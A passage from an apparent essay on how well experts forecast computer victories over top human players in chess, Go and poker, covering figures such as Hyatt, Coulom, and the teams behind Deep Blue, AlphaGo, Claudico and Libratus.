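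Levy's guess was 17 or 20 years later than his own curve, depending on which account of the curve is right. He had spent two decades beating programs by steering them into positions they did not understand, and that experience may have influenced him more than the ratings did. In the 1990 collection he proposed a way to give programs the knowledge he thought they would need to beat the champion, but Marsland and Schaeffer thought it would be hard to carry out. By then Levy had already lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, which did not have that knowledge, in December 1989, seven months after the survey.

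### The builders of fast machines

Some builders were still too optimistic. Hans Berliner led the work on Hitech, a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University, where Hsu and other students had built Deep Thought. Early in 1989 Berliner told the journalist Dominic Lawson that the university would have a machine stronger than the champion, Garry Kasparov, in about three years. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, 1989) also reported that Levy would happily bet £100,000 against this, a bet he would have won. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) gave Berliner's figure as four years, which was also too short.

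In 1990, after most of the team had moved to IBM, Hsu and colleagues planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. Based on the usual relation between speed and strength, its rating would be about 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's best. They thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

They were right about the approach, but the machine took much longer to build than they expected. Hsu later complained that after the team moved to IBM, it had to keep putting on exhibition games when it needed to be designing the machine. In February 1993, a prototype with 14 of the planned thousand chess chips lost a four-game match to Larsen. The version of Deep Blue that finally won was about a fifth as fast as the machine they had described, and its extra speed added fewer rating points than they had assumed.

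McCarthy, who had lost the 1968 bet, made a better forecast in June 1989. He thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware, probably including special chess hardware, would beat the champion within ten years. McCarthy (1989) regretted this in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, because he wanted chess to teach researchers about intelligence and thought that recent gains had come mostly from careful programming and more powerful machines. Deep Blue, which used special chess hardware, beat the champion eight years later.

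### Robert Hyatt and the isolated passed pawn

Hyatt had as much experience as anyone. His program, Cray Blitz, ran on some of the fastest computers in the world and had won the world computer chess championship in 1983 and 1986. In March 1993 Whitley asked him in the newsgroup whether he still expected a computer champion in 2000. Hyatt replied that he still believed it would happen, but after years of studying the difficulties he thought it was "farther away than most of us felt a couple of years ago". He now expected it between 2010 and 2020.

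His main example was the isolated passed pawn. A pawn, the least valuable piece, moves straight ahead and captures diagonally. If it reaches the far side of the board, its owner can exchange it for a queen, the most valuable piece after the king. A pawn is "passed" when no enemy pawn can block it or capture it on the way, and "isolated" when there are no friendly pawns on the neighbouring columns to protect it. An isolated passed pawn may win the game by becoming a queen. It may also be a burden, because stronger pieces have to guard it while the opponent brings up attackers, and it may still be captured.

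A good player can usually tell which of these will happen, and Hyatt had been trying for a couple of years to make a program do the same. The program could not just search for the answer, because both sides might need many moves to bring up their pieces before the pawn's fate was clear. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a program that sees 10 plies ahead would need a computer 60 million times as fast to see an outcome 20 plies away.

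That left the evaluation function, which would give a passed pawn much the same bonus whether the pawn was about to win the game or about to fall. Two weeks earlier, Cray Blitz had a solid position in a tournament game and created an isolated passed pawn. Its score for the position jumped, but its pieces became so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. In other games it had created a similar pawn and won. Hyatt described another program that gave a large bonus for a rook on the seventh row, usually a good place to attack pawns. There were no pawns there to attack, but the program left its rook on that row until it was too late to use it elsewhere.

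Hyatt knew about Deep Blue. He doubted that it would search 14 plies deep, but thought its tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it did. Even so, he expected players like Kasparov to survive the tactics and win because they understood the position better. He thought the programs already searched deeply enough and needed better chess knowledge.

Other insiders had reached similar conclusions. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records the views of a conference panel. Schaeffer, who had written a strong chess program, believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He argued that it was still easy to set up a position that a computer would completely misunderstand, even if it ran a thousand times faster. Marsland thought it could take up to twenty-five years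 for a machine to win a twelve-game match. Hsu was less impressed by chess knowledge. Capable players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and some of their changes had made the machine worse.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, four years and two months after Hyatt's message. Hyatt's original estimate of 2000 was three years too late. His revised one was 13 to 23 years too late, so several more years of hard work on the problem had made his forecast worse.

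Hyatt's own figures implied an earlier date. Two days after his first message, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. From Belle in 1983 to Deep Thought in 1990, the highest machine rating had risen by about 50 points a year. At that pace, the gap would close in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999.

Programs did misjudge passed pawns, but their ratings already reflected this weakness because they lost games over it. To put the date back by a decade or more, Hyatt needed a reason to think the weakness would stop ratings from rising. He had one, since programs were beating people mainly through tactics, and the very best players made so few tactical mistakes that the method might stop working against them. Kasparov had easily won both games of a 1989 exhibition against Deep Thought, and Larsen had just beaten the prototype. But this was another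 prediction that ratings would level off, and several of those had failed by 1993.

The Harvard Cup, in which American grandmasters played programs at 25 minutes a side, shows how much progress a run of defeats can hide. The humans won all six events between 1989 and 1995, according to the scores Müller and Schaeffer give.

| Year | Humans | Programs | Programs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 13½ | 2½ | 16% |
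| 1991 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 1992 | 18 | 7 | 28% |
| 1993 | 27 | 9 | 25% |
| 1994 | 29½ | 18½ | 39% |
| 1995 | 23½ | 12½ | 35% |

By the Elo formula, the programs played about 290 points below the grandmasters in 1989 and about 110 below in 1995. Programs had probably improved by more than this difference of about 180 points, because the 1989 entrants included Deep Thought and Hitech, while most of the later ones were commercial programs for small computers.

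### How strong was Deep Blue?

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament speed, but won the match 4–2. A Maclean's article now in The Canadian Encyclopedia, *chess master beats computer*, reports that Marsland thought it would take "another five or 10 years" before computers could beat any human. Fifteen months after the first match, an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

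Deep Blue may still have had the weakness that worried Hyatt. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, went through the 1997 games with Fritz, a commercial program, running on a laptop. He recalls in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that Fritz nearly always chose the same move as Deep Blue when the move depended on calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on judging the position. Kramnik remained convinced that Kasparov had been the stronger player and had lost his nerve. Soon after the match, Levy (1997) would say only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

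So Hyatt may have been right that programs would still judge positions poorly in 1997, but he was wrong that they had to improve at this before one could win a match. He also had in mind a long match for the title, which is a harder test because a weaker player is less likely to win over twenty games than over six. Kramnik drew an eight-game match with a version of Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006, the year that AI Impacts gives for superhuman chess. Even measured against 2006, Hyatt's estimate was at least four years too late.

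### What the players said

Kasparov made his forecasts as an expert player, with no machine of his own to judge by. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way", and offered advice to any grandmaster who was having difficulties. Ten months later, the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought. In a 1989 interview, which Winter translates from the French in *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" The following year he conceded to Hsu's team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

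Larsen was less absolute. After his win in 1993, he called it nonsense to think a machine could beat Kasparov in 1994, and added, "Maybe in twenty more years."

Winter's collection contains some better guesses by players. In 1963 the chess writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title "for centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Fischer, who became champion in 1972, wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually take the title, reasoning that this could not be as hard as getting a man to the moon.

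### How large were the errors?

The table measures each forecast against both the 1997 match and the 2006 rating milestone.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Error against 1997 | Error against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | by 1968 | 29 years early | 38 years early |
| 1981 | Thompson | 2006–2011 | 9–14 years late | 0–5 years late |
| 1986 | Levy's curve | 1994 or 1997 | 0–3 years early | 9–12 years early |
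| 1989 | Berliner | about 1992 | 5 years early | 14 years early |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | about 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, mean | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| 1989 | Levy's guess | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early | 14 years early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4–14 years late |
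| 1996 | Marsland | 2001–2006 | 4–9 years late | 0–5 years early |

Until the late 1970s, the insiders' forecasts were all much too early. Simon and Newell were about three decades early. McCarthy and the others who bet against Levy were eleven years early on an easier goal, beating Levy in a match, which no program did until 1989.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, some forecasts of when a machine would beat the champion were too early and others were too late. Berliner and Hsu's team, who were building faster machines, predicted dates about five years earlier than the actual win in 1997. Thompson in 1981, Levy in 1989 and Hyatt in 1993 predicted dates between 9 and 23 years too late, and Thompson and Hyatt had both been considering what their own programs could not do. The median Edmonton forecast was off by only three years, although the individual forecasts differed by decades.

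If success means a machine with a higher rating than any human, several of these verdicts change. Thompson's 1981 pessimism looks reasonable, and the Edmonton mean was almost exact. On either definition, the forecasts from Simon and Newell, Berliner, and Hsu's team were too early, and Levy's guess and Hyatt's revised estimate were too late.

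## Did Go programmers' failures foretell AlphaGo's date?

Chess forecasters could extend a rating curve because faster computers kept adding points, but Go programmers often had no such curve. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power did little for their programs from about 2000 to 2006. A new search method then led to quick gains for about six years, followed by nearly three slow years. During the slow period, Rémi Coulom guessed that it would take "maybe ten years" for a program to beat top players.

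### Hand-written knowledge, to about 2005

Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones comes off the board when the opponent surrounds it completely. Early programs chose moves using handwritten rules. Bruce Wilcox spent five years on a program that by 1979 could beat weak amateurs. It divided the board into zones and suggested moves from a large store of patterns Wilcox had collected from a strong player's games. Its first version did not look ahead to later moves.

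Later programmers added small searches, for example to work out whether one group could escape capture, but they did not try to search the whole board. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook was writing a program that he hoped would reach first dan. He concentrated on accurate evaluation and tried to avoid deep searches. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, then one of the strongest programs, dismissed brute-force search as worthless for Go in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). He later said that programs had got stuck where many human amateurs do, because they could manage local fights but could not judge the whole board.

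Each year the Ing Foundation in Taiwan matched the winner of its computer Go tournament against strong young players, usually trainee professionals, and offered larger prizes for wins with smaller handicaps. The list of matches on computer-go.info shows that programs won the 17-stone prize in 1991, the 15- and 13-stone prizes in 1995, and the 11-stone prize in 1997, then lost all nine games at nine stones between 1998 and 2000. The foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, with the top prize of more than a million US dollars unclaimed, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

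Even these handicaps overstated the programs' strength, because the trainees had little practice against them. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and 6-dan amateur, gave Many Faces a 29-stone handicap and still won. He analyzed the game in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. A few months later Many Faces won the foundation's tournament.

Some programmers concluded that they needed new methods. In their survey *Computer go* (2001), Bruno Bouzy and Tristan Cazenave argued that the standard methods of AI were useful in Go programs but would not produce a strong one. They were right, and they did not use this conclusion to predict when a strong program would appear.

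### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Bouzy then tried judging a move by playing random games from it and counting the wins. By 2003 this had produced only weak amateur play. In 2006 Coulom combined random games with a search tree in Crazy Stone, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related method the same year. Random games were a large part of the method that worked, and Bouzy had failed with them three years earlier.

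Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, divide Monte Carlo tree search into four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree it has built so far until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. **Simulation.** It plays random legal moves for both sides from there to the end of the game.
3. **Updating.** It adds the win or loss to the totals for every position on the path back to the start, and forgets the random moves.
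4. **Expansion.** It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step the program must divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule gives each move the score

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where w is the number of wins in the n simulations that began with the move, N is the number of simulations from the position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The program follows the move with the highest score. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 73 of 100 simulations and another has won 5 of 10. The first scores 0.73 + 0.22, or 0.95, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.69, or 1.19. The program therefore tries the second move next, although it has won less often, because ten simulations say little about it.

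When time runs out, programs usually play the move with the most wins. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 is a safer bet than one with 7 wins in 10, even though its success rate is lower.

The method needs no evaluation function, because the program can count the score at the end of each simulated game. It also benefits from faster computers, because every extra simulation improves the estimates. Its weakness is that random play gives poor estimates for positions in which one side must find a single exact sequence of moves. In the final of a tournament in March 2014, Crazy Stone treated a group of stones as safe when the group was about to lose a race to capture, and lost the game as a result. Programmers reduced such errors by making the simulated moves less random, for example by programming particular replies to certain small patterns of stones.

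### From nine stones to four, and then a stall

The table gives the earliest win over a professional that computer-go.info lists at each handicap on the full board.

| Handicap | Date | Program | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stones | August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan |
| 8 stones | September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan |
| 7 stones | December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan |
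| 6 stones | February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan |
| 5 stones | August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan |
| 4 stones | March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan |
| 3 stones | March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan |
| None | October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2 dan |

Programs' handicap fell from nine stones to four in less than four years. Zen's 20-point win over Takemiya surprised many people, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Zen also rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, an online Go server.

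Then the gains nearly stopped. In 2012 Zen won five of its six listed four-stone games against professionals. From 2013 to 2015 it won only one of at least seven. Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues, who had helped develop the Go program Fuego, wrote that progress had been slower over the previous few years.

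The stall may look worse than it was, since organizers rarely tested a smaller handicap. The list has only two three-stone games against professionals between March 2012 and the end of 2015, and the programs lost both. Professionals may also have made the earlier gains look too large. John Fairbairn, a writer on Go, argued in the forum discussion *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) that some professionals had gone easy on programs out of politeness. If they did so less as the programs improved, the programs made more progress than the steady handicap suggests.

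By May 2014, programs had been at a four-stone handicap for a little over two years. They had earlier taken two and a half years to get from six stones to five, so the match results alone were not strong evidence that Monte Carlo tree search was reaching its limits, though a forecaster could reasonably have suspected it.

### Deep networks and AlphaGo

Another group of programmers had been trying to make programs learn good moves from records of strong players' games. Thore Graepel, who later worked on AlphaGo, described one such program to the Taipei Times (2006). It chose a move in about ten milliseconds and played at roughly 10 kyu, far below first dan.

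Deep neural networks did this much better. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A deep network applies many layers of such calculations in turn. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that an eight-layer network, which did no searching, beat GNU Go, an older program based on hand-written knowledge, in 86 percent of games. The same month Chris Maddison and three colleagues, all of whom later worked on AlphaGo, reported that a twelve-layer network beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, their network also matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. The network still won only 11 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.

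In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe building AlphaGo from two kinds of neural network and a tree search. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. They first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted 57 percent of them correctly, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network from another group. They then trained a second version by having it play older copies of itself and adjusting its parameters so that it won more often. Without any search, this version won 85 percent of its games against the Go program Pachi.

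The value network estimates who will win from a position. The team first trained it on positions from complete human games. This failed because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, which led the network to memorize the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. This time the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

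AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but its networks guided the search. At each position in the tree, the program chose the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40 percent began with twenty times the bonus of a 2 percent move. The bonuses became equal if the search tried the first move 19 times and the second not at all. This let the search ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves without ruling any out.

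When the descent reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick simulated game. The team found that λ = 0.5, an equal mixture, worked best. With the value network alone AlphaGo was already stronger than every other program, but the mixture won at least 95 percent of games against versions that used only one of the two.

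Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone when giving it a four-stone handicap, the same handicap with which Crazy Stone had been beating some professionals. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal match but lost two of five faster, informal games to him.

In January 2016, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was still unsure how soon a machine would beat the very best players. He pointed out that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui (Conn, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, 2016). Two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game, after he had already lost the match (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016).

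### Who expected another decade?

Silver and colleagues cited three works for the claim that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away: Schaeffer's 2000 survey of game programs, Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go, and the 2014 magazine article that carried Coulom's guess. The two surveys appeared before Monte Carlo tree search existed, so the only recent forecast was Coulom's. Coulom, a programmer, said when he gave it that he did not like to make predictions.

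In January 2016, Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that AI researchers had not expected the result so soon, and the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Both may well have been right about their colleagues, but they were recalling opinions after the event, and neither gave names or numbers. Forecasts made beforehand varied a great deal.

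The best-known pessimist was Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player rather than a programmer. In 1997 he said that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. This was true, but it showed only how weak the programs were, not how fast they would improve. "I was way off, clearly," he wrote after Lee's defeat, in an email that the Deccan Herald printed.

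Even then, not everyone shared Hut's view. In *Re*, a message to an internet mailing list, Finney (1997) reported that in August 1997 players of an online betting game gave about a 60 percent chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. If the annual chance were constant, it would be about 4 percent, and the cumulative chance would have passed one half in mid-2014. Finney took the odds to mean that the players did not expect a win soon, but their forecast was much closer to the actual date than Hut's.

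That same year, Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach first dan and when one would beat the world champion. The strongest programs then played at around 1 kyu. John Tromp, a computer scientist and 1-kyu player, thought the predictions for first dan were optimistic and wondered whether people would bet $1,000 on them. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. Tromp's choice of date suggests that many of those predictions were for years before 2011.

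Tromp had improved to 2 dan by the time they settled the bet in London in the last days of 2010, and he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. In the forum's poll, 22 of 36 voters had picked him and seven had picked the computer. But Many Faces was probably not the strongest program available. According to a pre-match account on computer-go.info, Zen's KGS rating should have been high enough to beat Tromp, but Zen's author did not enter it. Tromp lost 3–1 to Zen in a January 2012 rematch, which the American Go E-Journal announced in *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012).

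Cook lost the bet, but his thirteen-year forecast was only about a year too optimistic, and his opponent had become stronger in the meantime. The optimists in his survey did even better if a first-dan rank on KGS counts, since Zen had one by 2009. Anyone who concluded from the 4–0 result that programs were far from Tromp's level would have been proved wrong within thirteen months.

It was harder to imagine a program beating professionals. In the 2010 forum discussion, Mike Novack wrote that programs would almost certainly not reach the strength of a high-ranking professional any time soon, even with another breakthrough as large as the last one. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a little over five years later. Novack had allowed for a new method but underestimated how much stronger it could make programs.

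In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in program strength and projected that programs would pass the best humans in about four years, in 2015. That was one year before Lee's defeat and two before Ke Jie's. The handicap table implies a similar date. Between August 2008 and March 2012, programs gained five stones, or about 1.4 a year. At that pace they would have made up the last four by early 2015.

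But Yamashita made his forecast before the stall. If he had repeated the calculation in May 2014, the result would have depended on the starting year. Programs had gained an average of about 0.9 stones a year since 2008, which would have put them level with professionals around the end of 2018. Over the previous two years alone, they had made no progress, so the calculation would have given no date.

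In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues gave no date but believed that programs would eventually match the best humans if programmers kept refining Monte Carlo tree search with "a dash of knowledge". In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's designer, had also guessed about ten years, although he expected a chess-style search to succeed. Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta gave the shortest forecast, saying early in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Bowling was a practitioner in poker rather than Go, and he spoke after the network results of December 2014, which Coulom had not seen.

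### A forecast for May 2014

We can work out what Coulom might reasonably have said by applying the earlier model, in which a field may succeed with either its current method or a new one. The milestone is a win over a professional without a handicap. The model's three inputs are all assumptions.

After the rapid gains of Monte Carlo tree search, a forecaster at the start of 2012 might have put the probability that the method could reach professional level at Go at 70 percent. Suppose a two-year stall had a 30 percent chance of happening if the method could reach that level and an 80 percent chance if it could not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the stall would lower the forecaster's probability to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.24), or 47 percent.

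Next, we assume a 10 percent annual chance of success if the method could work, because programs were still four stones short, had hardly improved for two years, and mostly came from very small teams.

The third input is the annual chance that someone would succeed with a new method. Go programming had seen one major change of method in the 46 years since the first program, which alone suggests about 2 percent. Neural networks for Go had been weak, reaching only a low amateur level on small boards. But deep networks had made large gains in image recognition since 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind early in 2014, so we assume 5 percent.

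With these inputs, the chance of a win by October 2015 is 13 percent, and the chance within ten years is 58 percent. It reaches 50 percent after a little less than eight years, so Coulom's "maybe ten years" was a slightly pessimistic but sensible guess. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range tried | Chance by October 2015 | Chance by May 2024 |
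|---|---|---|---|
| All at central values | – | 13% | 58% |
| Chance that tree search can reach the goal | 25% to 75% | 10% to 17% | 50% to 69% |
| Its annual chance of success if it can | 5% to 20% | 10% to 19% | 51% to 65% |
| Annual chance of success with a new method | 2% to 20% | 9% to 32% | 43% to 93% |

The ten-year forecast depends most on the annual chance of success with a new method, partly because we gave that chance the widest range. The wide range is justified because a forecaster in 2014 knew least about it. Halving and doubling the chance, to 2.5 and 10 percent, still gives forecasts of 46 and 76 percent. Doing the same to the annual chance for the current method gives 51 and 65 percent.

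Under these assumptions, two years of disappointing results should have lowered the ten-year forecast by only nine points. If the forecaster had ignored the stall and kept the original 70 percent, the ten-year forecast would have been 67 percent instead of 58.

The failures were also very weak evidence about new methods, because few people with much money or computing power were looking for one. On the weekend before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a student who had taken up Go programming only the year before won the small-board event at a Japanese tournament, according to computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open* (2015). AlphaGo, by contrast, had about twenty developers, and the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Around the end of 2014, specialists in game AI at one gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress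 in Go. A forecaster who knew that such an effort had begun should have used a figure much higher than 5 percent.

The network results of December 2014 were another reason to raise it. If a network that did not search could match a strong tree-search program, combining the two was an obvious next step. If we read Bowling's "at most five years" as a 90 percent chance of success within that time and leave the other inputs unchanged, the annual chance of success with a new method would have to be about 34 percent. An even chance within ten years, which is one reading of Coulom's guess, would require only about 3 percent. The gap is even larger because Bowling was forecasting a harder milestone than Coulom, but some of it must come from the eight months of news between their forecasts.

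## What did a lost poker match in 2015 say about the win in 2017?

In May 2015 four professionals beat Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University. Twenty months later Libratus, a new program from the same research group, beat four professionals by a wider margin. The group's members published what had gone wrong and what they changed. This differs from Go, where most of the programmers who had failed were not on the team that succeeded.

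### Why chess methods fail at poker

Both matches were heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. In no-limit poker a player can bet any amount up to all their chips, while in limit poker the size of each bet is fixed.

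A chess program can score a position from the board alone. In poker, a position's value depends on which cards each player may be holding, and the players' bets give clues to those cards. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), an article by one of Claudico's builders, describes a toy game that shows the problem. Suppose the pot holds one chip. Ann's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She may bet one chip, and if she does, Ben must call or fold.

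Ann averages half a chip if she bets only her winners, because Ben will always fold, and the same if she bets every hand, because Ben will always call. If she bets all her winners and half her losers, she averages three-quarters of a chip whatever Ben does. The value of betting a loser therefore depends on how often Ben thinks she bluffs, since she wins the pot if he folds and loses a chip if he calls.

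A poker program has to plan for hands it does not hold as well as the one it does. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, explain that the best strategy in one part of a game can depend on how a player would have acted in situations that never came up. Programmers aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. In two-player poker, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will at least break even in the long run.

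### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium by playing against itself, usually with a technique called counterfactual regret minimization. After each practice game, the program calculates how much more or less each possible action would have earned than its current strategy earns on average. It adds this difference to a running total for the action, called the action's regret. In the next game, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

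Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The opponent plays paper in the first game and rock in the second.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret after the first game | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| New probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret after the second game | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| New probabilities | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

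The probabilities keep swinging, but if two programs play each other this way, each one's average strategy approaches the equilibrium of one-third for each move. In poker, the program keeps separate totals for each decision it might face, such as what to do with a pair of nines after a raise.

Limit hold'em has about 10^13 such decision points. No-limit has more than 10^160, far too many for any computer to visit, so programmers shrank it to around 10^14 by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program had to treat it as one of the allowed sizes. For example, if an opponent bet a fifth of the pot and Claudico's nearest options were no bet and a quarter of the pot, it treated the bet as no bet one time in six and as a quarter of the pot otherwise.

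### From Polaris to Claudico

Programs beat professionals at limit poker before they did at no-limit. In July 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played four sessions of limit poker against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. The two professionals played the same deals with the cards reversed, which cancelled out much of the luck. They won two sessions, lost one and drew one, and finished $395 ahead, or about 40 minimum bets over 3,990 hands. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that the difference was not statistically significant, so the defeat was little evidence that Polaris was the weaker player.

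A year later an improved Polaris beat a team of professionals with three wins, two losses and a draw. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, credited much of the improvement to a new ability to recognize an opponent's style and switch strategies (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). In January 2015 the group announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Nobody could beat the resulting strategy even in a lifetime of play, according to *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Newall, 2018).

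In a no-limit match that began in April 2015, Claudico lost 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands to Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. It lost at a rate of 92 big blinds per 1,000 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), Carnegie Mellon's announcement, called the result a "statistical tie". Polk disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times, "I don't think they'd have the same attitude" if the program had been ahead (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, 2015). Ganzfried reports that the result was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent. On the usual two-sided test, this means that two equally good sides would produce a gap at least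 this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

Polk had the stronger argument. A forecaster who started with no idea which side was stronger should have come away from the match at least 95 percent sure that the professionals were. The size of their advantage was much less certain, and anything from about zero to nearly 200 big blinds per 1,000 hands was plausible. Even the central estimate of 92 left some hope of closing the gap. Ganzfried notes that earlier in 2015 Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, at a rate of 139 over 15,000 hands.

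### What the builders found

In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed only about a 25 percent chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33 percent against its opponent's pair of nines. The program had rounded down an earlier raise, so it was following a strategy for a pot to which it had contributed only about 7,000 chips.

 

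Ganzfried went through the logs with Polk, who agreed that the fold would have been reasonable if the pot had really been that small. Polk considered this error about the pot size the program's biggest weakness, and a professional who knew about it could choose awkward bet sizes on purpose. Allowing more bet sizes would have narrowed the gaps between them but made the game too large to solve.

Claudico already had a partial fix. In the last betting round it stopped using its stored strategy and solved the rest of the hand in real time, using the correct pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. In October 2015 Ganzfried suggested better real-time solving in the earlier rounds as a promising way to fix the problem.

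The second fault he described was that Claudico's solver grouped together worthless hands with and without a spade when three spades were on the table. The hand with a spade is a better bluff because the opponent is less likely to hold a flush (five cards of one suit). The team removed Claudico's very large bets partway through the match for this reason, but Kim later told Ganzfried that the professionals' analysis showed Claudico making money on them. The team may therefore have misjudged how much the flaw hurt Claudico's results, even though the flaw was real.

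### What changed by 2017

| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Big blinds per 1,000 hands | −92 | +147 |
| Computing, in processor-core hours | over 1 million | about 15 million |
| Real-time solving | last betting round | last two rounds, sometimes earlier |
| Unusual bets late in a hand | rounded to a known size | solved again with the exact bet |
| Repairs during the match | removed very large bets | added replies to unusual bets overnight |

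Libratus first computed a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. From the third betting round at the latest, it solved the rest of the hand in more detail, and it did so again whenever the opponent made a bet that its solution did not include. It no longer grouped similar hands at this stage, so this method dealt with both faults Ganzfried had described.

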